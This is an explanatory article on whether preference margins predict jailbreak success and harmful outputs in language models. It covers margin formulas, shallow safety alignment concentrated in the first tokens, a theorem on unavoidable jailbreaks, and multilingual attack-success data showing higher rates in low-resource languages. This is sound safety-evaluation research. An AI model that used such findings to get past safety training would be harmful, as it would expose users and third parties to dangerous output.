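# Preference margins as predictors of harmful outputs and jailbreak success

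## What are a preference margin and an attack success rate?

A preference margin is a number that compares the probabilities a language model assigns to two responses to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful. It is positive when the safe response scores higher. An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives a response judged unsafe. Measuring an ASR requires having the model write answers and a person or program judge each one. Margins have attracted interest because they take less work to measure, requiring only existing texts and access to the model's probabilities. In *MPO*, a paper on safety training in several languages, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that larger margins went with lower ASRs and proposed the margin as an indicator of safety.

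### How a language model scores a text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To generate a response, a program picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

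Scoring an existing response uses the same probabilities without the picking. The researcher supplies the whole response, and at each position the program looks up the probability of the token that actually follows. This procedure, teacher forcing, keeps the model on the given text even where it would have written something else. The likelihood of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities:

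$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $|y|$ its number of tokens, $y_{<i}$ the part of the response before token $i$, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$.

Such products shrink fast. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.74, has a likelihood below one in $10^{26}$. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum and keep the numbers in a range computers handle well. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and negative when it is lower. A value of −0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.61, and −0.3 to about 0.74. The sum of the log probabilities of all the tokens is the log-likelihood of the response.

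### Where preference pairs come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). In safety work, the preferred response is the safe one. The margin depends on the exact wording of both responses, so it matters who wrote them and who decided which was better.

Human labels are the classic source. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a model produces two answers to each prompt and human labellers mark the one they prefer. When several people rate the same pair, the majority decides. However, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that most datasets use a single rater or publish only the aggregate verdict. Users of those datasets therefore cannot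 tell a unanimous judgement from a narrow one.

HH-RLHF is a collection of about 160,000 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, drawn from conversations between crowdworkers and models. According to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), the workers chose the more helpful response in one part of the collection and the more harmful response in the other. These choices are relative, so if both responses are harmful, the "safe" one is only the less harmful of the two.

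PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset behind the margins in *MPO*, also labels each answer as safe or unsafe on its own. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected 265,000 question-answer pairs on 44,600 prompts, with answers from Llama-family models. The safety labels cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, and annotators rated harmlessness separately from helpfulness. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that more than 28 people did the labelling with help from models, and that they judged the response rather than the prompt. A reply to a harmful question can count as safe if it avoids enabling harm, so the preferred response need not be a refusal. *Suan* (2026) shows how the safety labels become preference pairs, with safe responses as the preferred ones and unsafe responses as the dispreferred ones.

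Models can also supply and rank the responses. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) splits many outputs of a model into safe and unsafe. The preferred response is the safe output that a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) scores highest, and the dispreferred response is the unsafe output it scores lowest. This selection makes the two responses differ more than two random outputs would. A simpler design pairs a refusal, which a model can write on request, with an answer that complies.

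Researchers mostly get preference pairs in other languages by translating English ones. Zhao and colleagues randomly sampled 100 English pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and translated them with Google Translate into Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They acknowledge that machine translation into low-resource languages, which have little training text, often introduces odd phrasing and errors. A model may give a clumsy sentence a low probability whatever its content, so translation quality can also affect the margin.

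### The raw margin and the problem of length

The simplest version subtracts one log-likelihood from the other:

$$M_{\text{raw}} = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

Computing a preference margin requires the log-probability of every token in both supplied texts. Anyone with the model's weights can obtain these, but an interface that returns only finished answers, or only the few most probable tokens at each position, does not provide them.

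*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) measures a preference margin on prompts that deserve a helpful answer rather than a refusal. Its "refusal preference margin" is the log-likelihood of a refusal minus that of the helpful answer, averaged over prompts not used in training. A positive value again means that the refusal scores higher, but on these prompts it indicates a fault.

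Alignment researchers used comparisons of this sort before they had a settled name for them. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote roughly fifty comparisons each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a residual category, and tested whether Anthropic's models scored the better answer higher. Each token adds a negative number to an answer's log-likelihood, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones even when each of their tokens is quite probable. To reduce this effect, they scored an answer $a$ to a question $q$ by $\log[P(a \mid q)/P(a)]$, which measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. Length lowers both probabilities, so much of its effect cancels. They report that the choice of score significantly affected their results.

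The direction of the length effect depends on the data. Chen and colleagues note that in general preference data the preferred response is usually longer, which lowers the raw margin. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse in safety data, where harmful answers tend to be long and refusals short. This raises the raw margin for a reason that has little to do with safety.

### The reference-adjusted margin

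Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, made the difference between two likelihoods into a training objective. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to preference pairs. It then trains the language model to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model at an earlier stage of training. A constant $\beta$ sets the strength of that restraint. The best possible model under these terms has a known form, given here in logarithms:

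$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The quantity $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it expensive even to estimate. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

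The last term contains the prompt $x$ but no response. Both responses of a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the term has the same value for each, and subtracting one reward from the other removes it. With the model under study, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one, what remains is the reference-adjusted margin:

$$M_{\text{adj}} = \beta \Big( \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big] \Big)$$

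DPO combines this difference with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. Under this model, the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(M_{\text{adj}})$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a margin of 2 gives about 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(M_{\text{adj}})$ over the pairs, which increases the margin.

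The adjusted margin can be rewritten as $\beta$ times the difference between the trained model's raw margin and the reference's raw margin. It therefore measures how much training has changed the raw margin, not its current value. Suppose the reference has a raw margin of −30 on some pair and the trained model has −10. With $\beta = 1$, the adjusted margin is +20, although the trained model still gives the harmful answer the higher likelihood.

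It also requires more access than the raw margin, since computing it takes token probabilities from two models. Developers rarely publish the intermediate checkpoint that would be the proper reference. Zhao and colleagues had to use the base models instead, from before any instruction training, and they list this among the reasons to distrust the result.

### The length-normalised margin

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) dispenses with the reference. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argued that a training objective should use a quantity close to the one that guides generation, and they chose the average log-probability per token. The corresponding margin is

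$$M_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

SimPO multiplies this by a constant $\beta$ and trains the model until the product exceeds a target $\gamma$. Computing this margin requires the same access as computing the raw margin. Zhao and colleagues use the same formula without the constants and call it the "reward gap".

Meng and colleagues also measured how often the adjusted and normalised margins disagree. They trained a model with DPO and found that the dispreferred response had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs with a positive adjusted margin.

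The raw and normalised margins can disagree just as plainly. Take a refusal of 12 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and a harmful answer of 200 tokens with an average of −0.3:

| | Tokens | Average per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (preferred) | 12 | −0.5 | −6 |
| Harmful answer (dispreferred) | 200 | −0.3 | −60 |
| Margin | | −0.2 | +54 |

The model looks very safe by the raw margin, because this exact refusal is $e^{54}$ times as likely as this exact harmful answer, a factor of nearly $3 \times 10^{23}$. It looks slightly unsafe by the normalised margin, because the typical token of the harmful answer is more probable than the typical token of the refusal. The raw margin of +54 comes entirely from the length of the harmful answer. If the researcher cuts that answer off after 20 tokens and its average stays at −0.3, its total rises to −6 and the raw margin falls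 to zero, while the normalised margin remains at −0.2.

The normalised version is not necessarily correct, though. Chen and colleagues caution that it may have little practical meaning, because models generate text from ordinary likelihoods and nobody knows how to make them generate it from length-normalised ones.

### The token margin

The fourth version does without response pairs. At a single position of the response it compares words that typically open or mark a refusal with words that typically open or mark compliance. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, use a fixed English list of 26 refusal expressions, such as "Sorry" and "guidelines", and 21 compliance expressions, such as "Sure" and "Step 1". They break the expressions into tokens, take the ten highest logits from each list and average them. With the sign that matches the other margins, the token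 margin at position $t$ is

$$M_t = \mu_{\text{refusal}}(t) - \mu_{\text{compliance}}(t),$$

where each $\mu$ is one of these averages. Park and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a positive value in their paper means that compliance dominates.

Measuring this margin at the last position of the prompt requires no generated text. Park and colleagues also track it from token to token as the model writes, which saves less because the model must generate some text. The measure needs either all the logits at a position or the log-probabilities of the listed tokens. They found that an interface that returns only the twenty most probable tokens is insufficient.

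### Attack success and the statistics of prediction

An ASR depends on a set of prompts, a model and a judge, which is the person, classifier or language model that labels the responses. The prompts may be plain harmful requests or jailbreaks, which are requests disguised with the intention of getting past the model's safety training. The two can give very different rates. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), plain prompts about violent crimes drew unsafe responses 1.56% of the time, and jailbreaks raised that rate by 15.11 percentage points. For sexual content, the rate for plain prompts was already 20.31%.

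Studies use different judges and rules. Zhao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the responses in their main tests and counted an attack as failed only if the model gave a meaningful refusal; an unrelated reply did not count as a refusal. Park and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier for unsafe content. Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack, and ASRs from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same rules. The number of prompts also limits precision. One response moves the ASR by 1 percentage point with the 100 prompts per language that Zhao and colleagues used to compare margins and ASRs, and by 1.7 points with the 60 prompts that Park and colleagues used for each combination of model and attack.

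A harmfulness score grades each response instead of giving it a yes-or-no label. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) uses a judge model to rate each response from 1 (extremely harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and tests the judge's agreement with human raters. The score can distinguish a response that barely counts as harmful from one that gives full assistance, while an ASR counts both as successes.

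Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the margin is positive. It ignores the size of the margin, so a few pairs with enormous values cannot dominate it as they can an average. It still depends on which version of the margin is used. Chen and colleagues scored four openly available preference-trained models on one set of general preference data and found ranking accuracies of 40 to 42% with the raw margin and 53 to 54% with the length-normalised margin.

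Rank correlation is a suitable way to test whether margins predict attack success across whole models or languages, each with one average margin and one ASR. It sorts the models or languages by each quantity and compares the two orders. A value of +1 means the orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no consistent relation. A margin that predicts safety well should have a rank correlation with the ASR close to −1.

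For single prompts, where the outcome is a success or a failure, the usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lower margins rank higher, so if 30 attacks succeed and 70 fail, the AUC is the share of the 2,100 success-failure pairs in which the successful attack has the lower margin, with ties counting half. The AUC depends only on the order of the margins, so an auditor who wants to flag risky prompts must still decide how low a margin has to be.

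## Why should a margin predict harmful output, and where can the inference fail?

A model scores and writes text with the same probabilities, so if it gives safe responses more probability than harmful ones, it should also write safe responses more often. Zhao and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that a larger reward gap means a higher probability of a safe response. The argument is exact for a model with only two possible responses, but it needs further assumptions for real models, which can write a vast number of responses.

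### A model with two responses

Suppose a model can answer the prompt $x$ only with the safe response $y_w$ or the harmful response $y_l$. Its chance of giving the safe one is

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(y_w) &= \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} \\
&= \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)]}} = \sigma(M_{\text{raw}}).
\end{aligned}
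$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ gives the second line. A raw margin of 3 gives a 95% chance of the safe response, and a raw margin of −3 gives 5%. In DPO the logistic function gives the chance that a rater prefers the safe response, whereas here it gives the chance that the model writes it.

Some theory suggests that good performance on many preference pairs reflects more than those particular pairs. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the lowest loss several preference-training methods can reach depends on how far apart the distributions of preferred and dispreferred responses are in the training data. For KTO, a method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad, the lowest loss is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1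 for distributions with no response in common. For DPO, they obtained only a bound.

In their model of safety data, the preferred responses to harmful prompts are refusals and the dispreferred ones comply. A fully trained model would therefore have learned to tell refusals from harmful answers in general. However, a model can tell them apart and still write harmful answers. The theorem is about texts in the training data and doesn't establish how often the trained model produces refusals or harmful answers.

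### Real responses come in many wordings

Let $R$ be the set of all refusals and $H$ the set of all harmful answers. The probability that the model refuses is the sum of the likelihoods of every refusal in $R$, and the same goes for harmful answers and $H$. A preference pair contains one member of each set, so it gives only a lower bound on each total:

$$\pi_\theta(R \mid x) \ge \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x), \qquad \pi_\theta(H \mid x) \ge \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

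These bounds are very weak, because any particular long text has a tiny likelihood. The difference between two lower bounds does not determine the difference between the totals. Consider two models that assign exactly the same likelihoods to the two responses of a pair:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| This refusal | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| All other refusals | 0.949 | 0.049 |
| This harmful answer | $10^{-26}$ | $10^{-26}$ |
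| All other harmful answers | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Raw margin | +53 | +53 |
| Chance of refusing | 95% | 5% |

The other margins do not distinguish these models either. If the refusal has 12 tokens and the harmful answer has 200, the length-normalised margin is about −0.28 for both models. The reference-adjusted margin is also the same for both if they share a reference model.

The missing information can be written as a single term. Let $a$ be the share of the total refusal probability that falls on this particular refusal, and $b$ the share of the total harmful probability that falls on this particular harmful answer. Then

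$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(R \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(H \mid x)} = M_{\text{raw}} + \log \frac{b}{a}.$$

A safety tester wants to know the left side, but the margin is only the first term on the right. The second term is −50.0 for Model A and −55.9 for Model B. The difference of 5.9 is small next to a margin of 53, but it is enough to make one model nearly always refuse and the other nearly always comply. Comparing raw margins is therefore reliable only if the second term stays almost constant across the models, languages or prompts compared, or happens to change in step with the margin.

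Mathematically, it need not be constant. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, note that harmful answers are usually long texts that can be worded in many ways. One model may spread its probability over more of these wordings than another model does. But a model does not learn each wording separately. Training that makes one refusal more likely probably makes similar refusals more likely too, and averaging over many pairs should reduce some of the random effects of wording. Margins may therefore predict behaviour quite well in practice, but researchers have to measure whether they do.

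The totals for $R$ and $H$ also don't have to add up to 1, because a model can give an evasive or unrelated reply that belongs to neither set. Such a reply can still count towards the ASR.

### Length normalisation and forced text

After dividing by length, the margin no longer corresponds to a choice probability. In the earlier example of a 12-token refusal and a 200-token harmful answer, the raw margin was +54 and the normalised margin was −0.2. If these were the only two possible responses, the model would almost certainly refuse. Putting the normalised margin into the logistic function gives 45%, which doesn't correspond to the probability of any model behaviour.

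Normalising is still useful because it reduces the effect of answer length. Each added token multiplies the number of possible wordings, so as the harmful answer gets longer, the share $b$ shrinks and the raw margin rises. But dividing by length also reduces the part of the log-likelihood that reflects how often the model gives harmful answers at all. If that rate rises from 5% to 95% and the share of each wording stays the same, the log-likelihood of the 200-token answer rises by 2.9, but the average per token rises by less than 0.015.

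Teacher forcing causes another problem because it measures the probability of a harmful answer's fiftieth token given the first 49, which a model with strong safety training may almost never write by itself. The scored texts also often come from other models. Zhao and colleagues, for example, scored Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 on answers from Llama-family models.

To measure how much the preceding text matters, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, scored a refusal and a harmful answer to each of 256 harmful instructions, using Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B before any safety training. For both kinds of response, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. Once a response has begun as a refusal or a harmful answer, the model is likely to continue it that way. Most of the tokens in a margin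 therefore measure how well the model continues a given text, and only the first few show which kind of text it would start.

### Safety training a few tokens deep

The first few tokens are also where safety training has had most of its effect, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

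The researchers then tested the corresponding base models, which had no safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma-7B for 85.4%. When the researchers started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue, the rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve much of its effect by making them start one.

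Qi and colleagues also compared the trained and untrained models token by token along harmful answers, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment. They suggested that training does little to change later tokens because human demonstrators rarely write a refusal that follows a harmful opening, and a model that always starts with a refusal is never penalized for what it would have written after a different start.

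Lyu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that after some position the base model gives the next token of the training response a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, and that the gradient of the logits with respect to the model's parameters is at most $C$ in size. At the start of training, the gradient of the later token probabilities is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so both DPO and ordinary training on example refusals change mainly the early tokens. However, the measured probabilities are well below near certainty. Lyu and colleagues regard values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text and claim support only for a weaker version of the first assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the pattern to early tokens influencing every later prediction, which gives them training signal from many terms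 of the loss.

Suppose the same 12-token refusal and 200-token harmful answer begin with different tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. Safety training then raises the probability of the refusal's first token to 0.9995, lowers that of the harmful answer's first token to 0.0005, and changes nothing else. The model now starts with the harmful answer's first token once in 2,000 attempts, down from half the time. The normalised margin moves only from −0.2 to about −0.11, so it still has the wrong sign. The raw margin rises from 54 to about 62.

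This dilution would matter less if the later tokens had the same probabilities in every model, because differences between margins would then come only from the openings. This may be nearly true for two versions of one model, but it isn't true across different models or languages, because ordinary text is also predicted better in some models and languages than in others.

But how shallow a model's alignment is depends on its training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers trained three models on preference pairs in stages and measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. At positions 20 to 100, the average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports high divergence from the base model throughout the response on safety data, after training that uses the model's reasoning. *ShallowDefend* (2026)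 still describes the alignment of current models as shallow, and its own method places most of the change in a short assessment that the model writes before deciding how to respond. A margin over the opening tokens should therefore suit some models much better than others.

### First-token scores and written answers

The token margin measures only the opening of a response, which makes sense if the opening matters most, but research on multiple-choice tests shows how this can go wrong. Testers often infer a model's choice from the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token, without letting it write an answer.

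In an early study, *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared these choices with what six older Llama-2 and Mistral-family models wrote in response to 414 opinion-survey questions. Under the loosest instructions, the smallest Llama-2 model's first-token choice differed from its written answer 66.2% of the time. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the disagreement ranged from 9.0% to 51.4%. Refusals were a major cause. The smallest Llama-2 model refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, but the first-token method still recorded a letter for each.

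In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced typos, swapped words and reordered the options. The written answers also changed less than the first-token choices in models where the two often disagreed. Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by its first tokens and 50.8% by its written answers.

In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) point out that the most probable first token may not be one of the options, or may only look like one, as "A" does in "A possible answer could be C". As a partial remedy, they placed a fixed phrase such as "my answer is:" at the start of the response and read the probabilities after it. Average accuracy rose by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points in eight models, and often matched the accuracy of fully written answers.

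Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, examined the probability that falls outside the permitted answers. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with five numbers to choose from. In all nine models, the five numbers typically held less than half of the next-token probability. In Qwen3-4B they held almost none, because the model was about to answer the quoted question. Comparing the five numbers' probabilities still produced a forecast, but its AUC averaged 0.493 over three Qwen3 models, no better than guessing. Adding a phrase that led up to the number raised the AUC to 0.615.

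A preference pair resembles this case, since its two responses hold only a tiny share of the total probability. But Guo and colleagues also found that such a comparison can work. They asked models whether an answer was true or false and compared the probabilities of these two words. Together, the words typically held less than a ten-millionth of the probability in the Qwen3 models. The comparison separated correct from incorrect answers with an average AUC of 0.660 on MMLU and 0.860 on a set of trivia questions. A tiny share of the probability is therefore a reason to check a margin against behaviour, but not a sufficient reason to reject it.

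None of these experiments measured harmful output. The same faults could affect a token margin if a model opens its refusals with words outside the list, or if it begins a safe answer with "Sure". In 2024 it was still unclear whether scores for complete responses do better, and Wang, Ma and colleagues called for studies that compare those scores directly with the text models write.

### Plain and disguised prompts

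Every formula so far contains the prompt $x$. A jailbreak replaces $x$ with a different prompt $x'$, which can change the probability of every response. A margin on the plain request gives no direct information about the disguised one. A tester can compute the margin on $x'$ instead, but only for known disguises.

Su and colleagues developed a statistical theory of this situation. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is its subject, and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker may change the query but not the concept. They first prove that a model that imitates its pretraining text well will also reproduce the harmful content in it. Their second theorem, titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is about models after safety training. They count a model as jailbroken when the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold $p$, which is small because an attacker can ask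 repeatedly.

The second theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, whatever the query.
- Safety training makes harmful answers less probable but does not remove them, and the model seldom gives meaningless replies.
- By changing the query, the attacker can move the model's distribution over answers towards harm by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$.

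Under these assumptions, the attacker finds a successful prompt with a probability of at least

$$1 - \gamma_s \,\big(1 - \Phi(a_\varepsilon)\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term $a_\varepsilon$ grows with $\varepsilon$ and with the number of possible harmful answers relative to safe ones. The factor $\gamma_s$ describes how densely trained models cluster in the region too far from harm for the attacker to reach.

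The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If safety training pushes models deep into that region, $\gamma_s$ becomes large, the bound falls to zero or below, and the theorem no longer excludes a safe model. The probability also refers to a model drawn at random from a distribution of trained models, so it does not determine whether a particular model is safe. Finally, the theorem takes as given $\varepsilon$, the quantity a tester would most like to know.

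The theory is still useful for thinking about margins because it relates safety under attack to the total probability of harmful answers and to how much disguising a request can change that probability. A margin computed for one pair of answers to one undisguised prompt measures neither the total probability nor the change.

Su and colleagues' own experiments show how much the second quantity matters. They tested a DPO-trained model on 100 harmful requests, and it produced no harmful output when the prompts were plain. Its average ASR across the plain prompts and ten kinds of attack was 28.4%. A variant with a modified training objective also scored 0% on the plain prompts, but averaged 20.9%. Even a margin that perfectly predicted behaviour on plain prompts therefore could not have distinguished these two models.

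### When the inference should hold

If this reasoning is correct, the evidence should show several patterns.

- Margins should track attack success better across versions of one model in one language than across different models or languages, because the shares $a$ and $b$ vary less.
- Averages over many preference pairs should predict better than the margin on a single prompt.
- Margins that give more weight to the opening tokens should do better than averages over whole responses, at least for models with shallow safety training. Pairs that the tested model wrote itself should do better than borrowed or translated text.
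- A margin on plain prompts should predict harmful answers to plain prompts better than it predicts jailbreak success. For jailbreaks, a margin on the disguised prompt should be the better guide.
- The relation should weaken when developers train on the margin itself, since training can change the likelihoods of the chosen texts more than it changes behaviour.

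## Does the margin track attack success across languages?

The main evidence that margins indicate safety comes from a comparison of languages by Zhao and colleagues. They found a strong relation, although the reasoning above would suggest a fairly weak one. In three models, languages with larger length-normalised margins had lower ASRs, with few exceptions. The pattern disappeared when they used the reference-adjusted margin instead.

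### One hundred prompts in six languages

The three chat models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues describe Llama and Gemma as centred on English and Qwen as bilingual in English and Chinese. They class English and Chinese as high-resource languages, Arabic and Korean as medium-resource, and Bengali and Swahili as low-resource.

Zhao and colleagues measured margins and ASRs on the same 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, in English and in the five machine translations. The prompts were plain harmful questions, disguised only by translation. Using the same prompts for both measurements makes the margin more likely to track the ASR.

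| | | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | Margin | 1.58 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| | ASR | 9% | 22% | 15% | 50% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma-2 | Margin | 2.32 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| | ASR | 0% | 9% | 4% | 14% | 24% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 | Margin | 1.87 | 1.81 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | ASR | 13% | 9% | 20% | 21% | 69% | 98% |

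Zhao and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. The rank correlations calculated from their table are −0.94 for Llama, −1.00 for Gemma and −0.89 for Qwen. (All the correlations with ASR in this section were calculated this way and do not appear in the paper.) In Gemma, ranking the languages from lowest to highest margin gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest ASR. Only Bengali and Swahili are out of place in Llama, while Bengali, Swahili, English and Chinese are out of place in Qwen.

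The size of a margin is harder to interpret than its rank. All eighteen margins are positive, including Qwen's in Swahili, where the ASR is 98%, so a positive average margin doesn't mean that a model usually responds safely. A larger difference in margin also doesn't always come with a larger change in ASR. Llama's margins for Chinese and Korean are only 0.07 apart, but its ASR is 22% in Chinese and 50% in Korean. Its margins for English and Arabic are 0.98 apart, but its ASR is just 6 points higher in Arabic. Pearson correlations, which take these sizes into account, are −0.81 for Llama, −0.73 for Gemma and −0.80 for Qwen, all weaker than the rank correlations.

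### How much six languages can establish

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. Six languages can be ranked in 720 orders. If every order were equally likely, a rank correlation as strong as Gemma's would occur in 1 of the 720, one at least as strong as Llama's in 6, and one at least as strong as Qwen's in 12. However, the three models' results are not independent, because the models answered the same questions in the same translations and their training data probably favour the same languages.

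A correlation over six points is also fragile. Adding a seventh language with the largest margin and the highest ASR would weaken Gemma's rank correlation from −1.00 to −0.25. The −1.00 also depends on small differences. Gemma's margins for Bengali and Swahili are 0.42 and 0.41, and its ASRs for them differ by two responses out of 100. Zhao and colleagues report no standard errors for the margins, so it is unclear whether such differences would hold in a new sample of 100 pairs.

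A bigger problem is that English and Swahili differ in many ways besides safety, and the experiment controls for none of these differences. Resource level is one of them. Ranking the six languages only as high-, medium- or low-resource, without running a model, gives a rank correlation with ASR of −0.84 for Llama and Gemma and −0.96 for Qwen. The margin predicts ASR better than this crude ranking in two models and worse in the third.

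Arabic is the best evidence that the margin contains information about attack success beyond a language's resource class. Arabic is in a lower resource class than Chinese, but it has a larger margin and a lower ASR in Llama and Gemma. It also has a larger margin and a lower ASR than Korean, which is in the same class, in all three models. Resource class cannot explain either result, but this is only one language, and in Qwen the ASR difference between Arabic and Korean comes from a single response.

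### Checks against other harmful prompts

Zhao and colleagues also tested the three models on two other sets of prompts before applying their training method, to get a baseline. MultiJail has 315 harmful English prompts, which native speakers translated by hand into nine languages. AdvBench-X has about 500 harmful instructions, also translated by hand. Comparing these baseline ASRs with the margins from the original prompts tests whether margins from one set of prompts can predict behaviour on another.

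| Rank correlation of the margin with the ASR on | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same 100 prompts | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.89 |
| MultiJail | −0.83 | −0.83 | −0.87 |
| AdvBench-X | −0.94 | −0.89 | −0.89 |

The Gemma correlation for MultiJail slightly understates the link between margin and attack success. The paper gives ASRs of 14.61% for Korean and 14.60% for Swahili, a difference smaller than one prompt out of 315. Treating them as a tie changes the correlation to −0.90.

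The relation therefore doesn't depend on the particular 100 prompts or on machine translation of the prompts that the models answered. This is useful because an auditor would want a margin from a small sample to be informative about harmful requests in general. But the check adds no new languages or models, and it uses the same judging method as Zhao and colleagues' main tests. It also cannot rule out that the margin and the ASR both depend on some other difference between the six languages.

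The margin also clearly fails to predict one result on MultiJail. Llama's ASR there is highest for Korean, at 52.38%, although its Korean margin of 0.29 is well above those for Bengali and Swahili. Its ASR for Swahili is 37.78%, compared with 57% on the first set of prompts.

ASRs can shift much further when the judge changes too. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of the same Llama model on 75 prompts from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, with the small classifier Llama-Guard-3-1B as the judge. The model gave no unsafe responses in English and eight (10.7%) in each of Swahili and Bengali. Zhao and colleagues found 57% and 55% for these two languages, under a rule that also counts irrelevant replies as successes. English is the safest language in both studies, but converting a margin of 0.05 into an expected ASR would require specifying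 the prompts and the judge first.

### The same comparison with the reference-adjusted margin

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with the reference-adjusted margin, setting $\beta$ to 1 and using each model's base version as its reference. They kept the same pairs and ASRs.

| | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Rank correlation with ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
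| Llama-3.1 | 27.02 | 25.09 | 27.85 | 22.82 | 32.21 | 29.77 | +0.43 |
| Gemma-2 | 214.57 | 63.92 | 88.46 | 45.54 | 80.62 | 96.60 | −0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 | 13.84 | 12.31 | 19.76 | 9.77 | 5.04 | 23.77 | +0.09 |

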